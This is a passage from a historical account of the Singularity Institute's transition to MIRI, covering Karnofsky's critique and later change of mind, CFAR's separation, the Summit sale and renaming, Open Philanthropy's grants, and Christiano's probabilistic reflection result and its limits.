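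Muehlhauser had no management experience when he took over. He wrote that he had solved almost every problem by reading what experts advised, consulting people who had solved it before, and doing what they said. Much of the advice was in a "For Dummies" handbook on running charities. When he telephoned the Institute's advisers after his appointment, most said that nobody there had ever asked them for advice. He concluded that the barrier to many of these changes had been "a gap in general rationality", not a lack of money. He also recalled that as an intern in 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate.

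Yudkowsky then said that Muehlhauser had misunderstood him. He said he had known that he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. The money, he said, had kept the Institute running long enough to find and pay Muehlhauser. After they talked, Muehlhauser wrote that several of Yudkowsky's apparent mistakes now looked harder to foresee or avoid.

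The two accounts are compatible, since money can keep a badly run charity going until somebody competent arrives. But Muehlhauser's version matters more to a donor, because it means that for years extra money would not have bought the basic improvements, which nobody was trying to make. A commenter with inside experience of other charities, including the Wikimedia Foundation, thought this was quite ordinary and that small charities often take years to learn such things.

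### Advice to donors

Many supporters had told Karnofsky that the stakes were high enough to justify a donation even if the Institute had only a tiny chance of success. He rejected this as Pascal's Mugging, as he had in 2010, and observed that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected it too. He also warned that people tend to overestimate an unproven organisation's chances because most of the organisations they have heard of are successful ones. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute did not rely on tiny probabilities, because it argued that its chance of a large impact was not tiny. The dispute therefore depended on the evidence about the Institute itself.

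Karnofsky thought that reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising cause, but that being the only group working on a problem did not entitle an organisation to support. He suggested that donors put their money into a donor-advised fund with "existential risk" in its name. Such a fund is an account at a public charity that makes grants on the donor's recommendation. It would hold the money until a better recipient appeared, and its existence would give the Institute a reason to improve. He did not want to cut the Institute off entirely, and the case for giving it some funding seemed stronger to him than the case for giving it as much as it had.

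Muehlhauser objected that the charity holding the account could legally ignore the donor's wishes. Karnofsky answered that large providers such as Fidelity and Vanguard were unlikely to do so, and Muehlhauser looked into it and agreed. Muehlhauser's stronger objection was that the Institute already had donors, staff and experience with an unusually difficult cause, so reforming it would probably be easier than starting a new organisation, and cutting its funding just as it improved would be a waste. Wei Dai asked Karnofsky what kind of organisation would meet his standard, and how likely one was to appear within five or ten years if donors saved their money. Without such an estimate, a donor could not tell how long the fund might sit idle.

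The effect of this advice on donations is hard to measure. Some readers of Muehlhauser's reply announced gifts in response, one of $3,000 and another of $1,100. Another reader said Karnofsky had persuaded him, and one thought less of the Institute after reading Yudkowsky's defence of it. GiveWell had also influenced donors before May 2012. When the Singularity Institute (2011) reported that its end-of-year drive had raised only 20 per cent of its $100,000 goal, a commenter cited the staff's statement to GiveWell that they had no immediate plans for new money. The Institute replied that the staff's answers to GiveWell had not represented its position well.

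The Institute's income was just under $950,000 in 2011, the last full year before the critique. In a 2015 review of AI risk, Open Philanthropy put the yearly budget of the renamed organisation, MIRI, at about $1 million, and on a later grant page it put MIRI's 2015 income at $1.6 million. Donors did not abandon the organisation, but these totals cannot show what it would have raised without the critique, because over the same years it changed its management, gave up the Summit and benefited from growing public interest in AI risk.

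### How CFAR separated

The Institute was already setting up the training organisation planned in *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* when Karnofsky wrote his post, which mentioned it. The new organisation's founders were Anna Salamon, who had managed the Institute's visiting fellows; Julia Galef, a writer; Andrew Critch, a mathematician; and Michael Smith, a specialist in mathematics education.

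The Institute hoped to benefit from the new charity as well as to end the "branding confusion". In an internal list of reasons for helping to launch CFAR, Muehlhauser had written that the staff needed to improve their own rationality and learn how to train better reasoners than any then alive. He also pointed out that CFAR, unlike the Institute, could develop commercial products without neglecting its mission. CFAR could therefore take the kind of market test that Karnofsky wanted.

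CFAR held its first workshops, which were short residential courses, in May, June and July 2012. The first was under way as the argument over Karnofsky's post began, and Muehlhauser explained that one of Yudkowsky's comments was brief because Yudkowsky was busy at the workshop. SPARC, a summer programme in applied reasoning for mathematically gifted school students, followed in August. Yudkowsky planned to start writing up the open problems in Friendly AI only after SPARC ended, so the new teaching programmes were still occupying the Institute's main researcher. In his July reply, Muehlhauser already treated CFAR as an organisation with its own mission, and the separation was complete by early 2013.

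The split dealt with much of Karnofsky's complaint about unrelated activities, because the Institute no longer had to justify rationality courses as part of AI research. It did not address his doubt that the people involved had any special insight to teach, which now applied to CFAR. After about five years without its main workshops, CFAR announced in September 2025 that it would resume them, with pilots in California that November and near Austin, Texas, in January 2026.

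### Karnofsky's reassessment

By September 2016 Karnofsky was running Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk one of its priorities. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) described how he had gone from sceptic to advocate.

Karnofsky thought his main mistake was how he had interpreted the silence of experts. In 2012 he took it as a sign that good counterarguments existed, because he assumed that any important subject has a community of qualified people. His best guess was that these counterarguments concerned the difference between tools and agents. In the longer memo for Open Philanthropy, he explained how he came to abandon this belief. He moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed mostly uninterested in the Institute's questions, or afraid of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons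 for dismissing the danger.

Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before its release and thought its message very similar to the Institute's, though more carefully stated. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, agreed that giving machines the right goals was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms unconvincing, and saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Reports from a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico in early 2015 convinced him that no established field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about these risks than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

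He also came to think that agents might be easier to build than tools, because of the success of reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding its actions. He did not give up on tools altogether. He became less insistent on feedback as well, because his reading in the history of science and philanthropy had turned up more people than he expected who had achieved a great deal mainly through reasoning. He still thought that many people concerned with AI risk gave feedback too little weight.

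Karnofsky did not think he had been stubborn or illogical in 2012, and said that new evidence had changed his mind. Most of that evidence came after 2012, but his inference from experts' silence was weak even then, since experts may say nothing about a question because they have never studied it. He retracted his views on the importance of the problem much more than his assessment of the Institute as it was in 2012. He wrote that MIRI had since improved its operations and answered some of his criticisms, particularly about its lack of focus, which implies that he still thought those criticisms had been fair at the time.

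### The 2016 grant

Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $500,000 in August 2016, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2016), a record kept by Good Ventures, the foundation that funded most of Open Philanthropy's grants. MIRI (2016) called the award the largest grant it had received.

The grant came with an unusually blunt assessment of MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all on the theory of how a highly reliable reasoning system should work. One topic was how such a system should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has no time to check. Four technical advisers, including Amodei and Christiano, and eight outside academics took part in the reviews, and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours studying the research agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and that the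 agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other work it might fund. It judged the five results comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years.

MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not the work was good, unless they had time for much longer discussions, so the poor reviews are less decisive. This also left donors with no easy way to check the research, which was close to Karnofsky's complaint in 2012.

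Open Philanthropy therefore declined to give $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It gave the smaller sum partly because its assessment might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the work and Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most favourable of the advisers. It also wanted more researchers in the field, and credited MIRI with describing the problem of giving AI the right goals when hardly anyone else was paying attention. MIRI's substantial early support for CFAR and SPARC, both of which Open Philanthropy now funded, also counted in its favour.

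Open Philanthropy's reservations went beyond the technical work. MIRI had little contact with universities and very little practical experience of machine learning. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. It expected that within two years it would want a stronger case for the research. The following year, it renewed and increased its support, with $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

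## The last Summit, its sale, the new name and the first research workshop

Karnofsky had complained that the Institute's activities had little to do with its goals. The Singularity Summit, the most public of those activities, went ahead as usual in October 2012, and the Institute sold it two months later.

### The October Summit

The Institute held the 2012 Summit, the last before the sale, at the Masonic Center in San Francisco on 13 and 14 October. Speakers included the psychologists Steven Pinker and Daniel Kahneman, the animal scientist Temple Grandin, Peter Norvig of Google, and Ray Kurzweil, who had helped found the series in 2006. More than 600 people came, according to MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012), compared with over 900 at the New York Summit the year before. The BBC, the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Verge* and PolicyMic covered the event.

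Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke about predictions of human-level AI. He had studied them with Kaj Sotala, whom the Singularity Institute hired that year. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that two of the Institute's researchers had collected from publications going back to 1950. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range.

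Armstrong and Sotala tested two popular ideas about AI predictions. The first, the Maes-Garreau law, holds that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. The pair could estimate the predictor's lifespan in 55 cases, and only 12 of those predictions fell within five years of the expected death. The second idea, that AI always seems to be 15 to 25 years away, fit the data better. Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 by other people. Because the two groups' predictions were so similar, the pair concluded that expertise added nothing.

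That conclusion came from misreading a spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the data did not separate experts from non-experts. One column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and the 62 "experts" were the entries marked "expert authority". That group left out experts who argued from a model and could include journalists who relied on experts. Kurzweil and four other people appeared both in it and among the supposed non-experts. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title, and pointed out that Grace could find the mistake only because he and Armstrong had published their data.

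Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the predictor's occupation. AGI researchers put human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead in 54 per cent of their predictions, futurists in 47 per cent, other AI researchers in 27 per cent and everyone else in 13 per cent. The data were sparse, but they show some clustering and do not support the claim that all groups predict alike.

### The sale to Singularity University

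On 6 December 2012 Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit. It also bought the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org. Despite the similar name, Singularity University was a separate educational organisation, which Kurzweil had founded with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. It planned a larger Summit covering all the subjects it taught, from biotechnology and energy to design, with the Institute as co-producer "in some succeeding years".

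Neither side's announcement gave a price. Muehlhauser described the proceeds as "a sizable chunk of funding" in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). Most of the money went into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team, so the Institute still had to raise its running costs from donors.

According to the same newsletter, Singularity University first approached the Institute in late 2011, months before Karnofsky published his post, so the critique did not start the negotiations. It may have made the Institute more willing to sell, since the August 2011 plan had included a proposal to expand the Summit abroad, but Muehlhauser said in his announcements that he sold it because he wanted to concentrate on research.

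The Institute was also losing the people who had built the conference. Michael Vassar had stepped down as president a year earlier, though he remained on the board. Muehlhauser credited Vassar with nearly doubling the Institute's budget between 2009 and 2011, and called the sale "the non-profit equivalent of a successful exit". Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, had organised the last three Summits. She married and moved to Michigan towards the end of 2012, so the Institute would have needed a new organiser if it had kept the Summit. Muehlhauser gave the move and the sale as the reasons for her departure.

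### The new name

The sale agreement required the Institute to change its name so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. Muehlhauser also said that the meaning of "Singularity" had broadened since 2000.

The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) on 30 January 2013. In the announcement, MIRI (2013) said it had tested possible names through market research. Researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded narrow or "partisan", and warned that an organisation's activities may change. MIRI therefore chose a general name, like those of the Santa Fe Institute and the Institute for Advanced Study. It could not obtain the address miri.org, so it used intelligence.org. MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) introduced the new website on 28 February.

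In the LessWrong discussion *Singularity Institute is now Machine Intelligence*, one reader passed on a suggestion that "Volcano Lair Doom Institute" would have been cooler. The same reader approved of the name change because "Singularity" had lost its meaning and gave newcomers strange associations.

### The turn to research

Muehlhauser explained the new direction in the Singularity Institute's December 2012 newsletter. He wrote that movement-building had produced a community of supporters and a pool of possible researchers, and that the Institute could now declare "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". He said qualified people were available if the Institute could afford to hire them.

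The winter fundraising drive was for far less than the few million dollars a year he thought a research team would need. Eight donors offered to match gifts up to $115,000, which would bring in $230,000 if other donors gave the full amount. By the January newsletter, those other donors had given $93,000, and the Institute had moved the deadline from 5 to 20 January.

In its appeal for the drive, which is still on MIRI's website, the Institute counted 11 new research publications in 2012. In January Muehlhauser wrote that it had published more peer-reviewed papers in 2012 than in all earlier years combined, as he had forecast, but added that some of them had been delayed until 2013.

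In October 2013, Muehlhauser gave further reasons for the change when he and Yudkowsky met Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher. According to the transcript MIRI (2014) published, he thought nobody else would make technical progress on Friendly AI, and he expected to learn some things about the wider strategic picture only by trying to build such systems. Technical problems also attracted more able people and more interest from universities than strategy did. CFAR, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for Effective Altruism had taken over much of the Institute's other work.

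### A week in Berkeley

The Institute had already tried the new approach in November 2012, when it held a one-week research workshop at its Berkeley headquarters. Its 2011 plan had proposed workshops of this kind. Yudkowsky worked with Paul Christiano of the University of California, Berkeley, and two Google employees, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. Bárász was also one of the eight donors behind the winter drive.

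The Institute mainly wanted the workshop to show how large a research team should be and whether the chosen problem was tractable. It saw only a small chance of a significant result in a week. Afterwards the participants estimated that they had done enough work for one to three papers, but the December newsletter included no conclusion about team size.

Christiano arrived with the central idea, and the group spent most of the week proving that one version after another would fail. A version that seemed to work emerged the day after the workshop was due to end. This may be why the December newsletter dated the workshop 11–17 November, while MIRI (2013) gave 11–18 November.

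The problem concerned an AI that rewrites its own code. Before switching to a new version, a cautious one might try to prove that whatever the new version proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that what it proves is true. It can prove this only about weaker systems, so each version of the AI would have to rely on less mathematics than the one before. Researchers at MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle. Christiano hoped to get around it by using probabilities in place of truth and proof.

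### Tarski's theorem

Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a rich enough language cannot define its own truth. The language of arithmetic is rich enough because a logician can give every sentence φ a code number, written 'φ', and then use statements about numbers to talk about sentences. A model of arithmetic is a structure in which every sentence is either true or false, such as the ordinary whole numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) states that, for any model of the standard axioms, there is no formula θ in the language such that, for every sentence φ, θ('φ') is true exactly when φ is true.

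To see why, suppose that such a formula exists and call it True. A standard method in logic, the diagonal lemma, produces a sentence *L* that is true exactly when True('*L*') is false. But True('*L*') is supposed to be true exactly when *L* is, so *L* would be true exactly when it was false.

Logicians usually respond by defining truth for one language in another, richer language. No language then defines truth for its own sentences, as a self-examining AI would need its language to do. Others allow some sentences to be neither true nor false. Christiano and his co-authors objected that such a language provides no way to test whether a sentence is undefined, and that many useful statements become undefined along with the paradoxes. They presented their alternative in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI released the paper that March in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection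 paper* (2013), describing it as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

### The reflection principle

The paper gives every sentence a probability. The function *P* that assigns these probabilities must be coherent, meaning it comes from assigning models weights that add up to 1. The probability of φ is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Contradictions therefore get probability 0, logical truths get 1, and *P*(φ) equals *P*(φ and ψ) + *P*(φ and not ψ).

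The language also contains a symbol for *P*. *P*(φ) is the number the function assigns to φ, and *P*('φ') is the expression in the language that is meant to refer to that number. Coherence alone does not guarantee that they agree. A coherent *P* could assign probability 1 both to φ and to the false statement that *P*('φ') is 0.

The reflection principle rules this out. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*:

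if *a* < *P*(φ) < *b*, then *P*(*a* < *P*('φ') < *b*) = 1.

If *P* gives φ a probability of 0.42, for example, it must give probability 1 to the statement that this probability lies between 0.41 and 0.43, but not necessarily to the statement that it is exactly 0.42.

This small allowance prevents the paradox. Take a sentence *G* that is true exactly when *P*('*G*') < 1:

1. Suppose that *P*(*G*) is less than 1, and choose a rational number *b* between *P*(*G*) and 1. By the reflection principle, *P* gives probability 1 to the statement that *P*('*G*') < *b*.
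2. Whenever that statement is true, *G* is true as well. So *P*(*G*) = 1, which contradicts the supposition. Therefore *P*(*G*) must be 1.
3. If the principle also covered exact values, *P* would now have to give probability 1 to the statement that *P*('*G*') = 1. In that case *G* would be false, and *P*(*G*) would be 0.
4. The actual principle requires only that *P* give probability 1 to statements such as *P*('*G*') > 0.9, *P*('*G*') > 0.99 and so on. All of these are compatible with *G*.

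*P* therefore gives probability 1 to the false statement that *P*('*G*') is less than 1, but the error is smaller than any positive rational number. Similarly, a sentence that is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.3 gets a probability of 0.3.

It remains to show that some *P* satisfies the principle for all sentences at once. Nate Soares, who later directed MIRI, sketched the proof in *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*:

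1. Take the set of all coherent functions that give probability 1 to the axioms of a chosen theory. This set is not empty, it is closed and compact in the sense used in topology, and any weighted average of two members is also a member.
2. For each function *P* in the set, list every correct statement of the form *a* < *P*('φ') < *b*. Together these describe *P* as closely as anyone likes.
3. Match *P* with all the functions in the set that give probability 1 to everything on its list.
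4. Apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which says that under suitable conditions at least one member of such a set must be matched with itself. That function gives probability 1 to a correct description of itself, as the reflection principle requires.

The last step requires the strict inequalities. If *P*(φ) lies strictly between *a* and *b*, every sufficiently similar function also gives φ a value strictly between them. This provides the continuity that Kakutani's theorem needs. Exact values would not provide that continuity, because a sequence of probabilities can approach 1 without ever reaching it.

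### Limits of the theorem

The proof shows that a suitable *P* exists but gives no way to compute one, so no AI could use the result directly.

An AI that reasoned with *P* would still lack a general reason to trust a successor built in the same way. The reflection principle is true of *P*, but *P* cannot give probability 1 to the principle as a single general statement without contradiction. A later post, *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence*, proves the stronger result that if the principle is true of *P*, then *P* must give probability 0 to the combined claim that *P* is coherent and that a version of the principle holds inside the language. Researchers had hoped to start from a small positive probability and increase it by repeated updating, but this result ruled that out.

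*Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* describes another problem with the sentence *G*. *P* gives probability 1 to *G* and to each of the statements *P*('*G*') > 0.9, *P*('*G*') > 0.99 and so on. The usual rules of probability then require it to give probability 1 to all of them being true together. But no ordinary number is below 1 and also above 0.9, 0.99 and every later number in the series. *P* therefore assigns all its probability to strange models containing infinitely large "whole numbers", and none to the ordinary ones. Weakening the rules so that probabilities need add up only over finitely many alternatives avoids this problem.

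Campbell-Moore (2015) made a related criticism in *How to Express Self-Referential Probability*, published in a peer-reviewed logic journal. A probability function should satisfy the Gaifman condition, which says that the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as *n* grows, of the probability that one of the first *n* numbers has it. Campbell-Moore noted that Christiano's construction badly violates this condition. For instance, *P* gives probability 1 to the statement that *P*('*G*') is below 1 − 1/*n* for some *n*, but probability 0 to that statement for each particular *n*.

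This could have practical consequences for an AI. Suppose it has an important task that it can do on any day. Each day it might put the task off because it is sure that a later version of itself will do it. If every later version reasons the same way, the task will never get done. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) called this the procrastination paradox. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI research associate, showed that it also arises in the probabilistic logic.

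The participants in the October 2013 meeting disagreed about whether any of this would help to make AI safe. Karnofsky asked whether MIRI's technical work was likely to directly affect the outcome. Steinhardt doubted that AI researchers in general saw self-reference as an important problem, or that mathematicians had the best skills for the job. Amodei did not see why an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision system that nobody fully understood.

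Yudkowsky replied that he would accept such a component in a Friendly AI if its learning algorithm was well understood and it did not make decisions about policy. He wanted much more rigour wherever a system changed its own code, because a mistake there could permanently alter its goals. His answer explains why he cared about the November problem, but he assumed an AI that rewrites itself and relies on proofs to decide when to do so. The theorem is much less useful if developers build AI by training neural networks and testing them.

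### Later work

Christiano presented the result at Harvard on 15 October 2013, as MIRI's *Probabilistic Metamathematics and the Definability of Truth* (2013) records, and was still preparing a journal version. Two years later, Campbell-Moore described the paper as unpublished. By then Christiano had begun to address the lack of an algorithm. He proposed a practical method of assigning probabilities to logical sentences that relaxed the demand for full logical consistency, in a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014).

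*Reflective Oracles* (2015) applies a similar idea to computer programs. A program can query an imaginary device, the oracle, about whether the probability that some program outputs 1 is greater than *p*. The oracle may answer at random if the probability is exactly *p*. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong, but the oracle can answer yes half the time, which makes the probability exactly one half.

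Like the function *P*, these oracles are mathematical ideals. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant and four co-authors, 2016) described an algorithm that a computer can in principle run. The algorithm treats each logical sentence as a share that pays one dollar if the sentence is true, and uses the share's price as the sentence's probability. It can also handle sentences about its own probabilities.

Logicians have continued to find similar limits. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) uses a sentence almost identical to *G* to show that even a modest set of axioms becomes inconsistent with the rule that if a sentence has probability 1, then the statement that it has probability 1 also has probability 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* proves that the language of arithmetic cannot define any function that, unlike *P*, satisfies the Gaifman condition and keeps the ordinary meaning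 of arithmetic. Such a definition would also define arithmetical truth, which Tarski had shown to be impossible.
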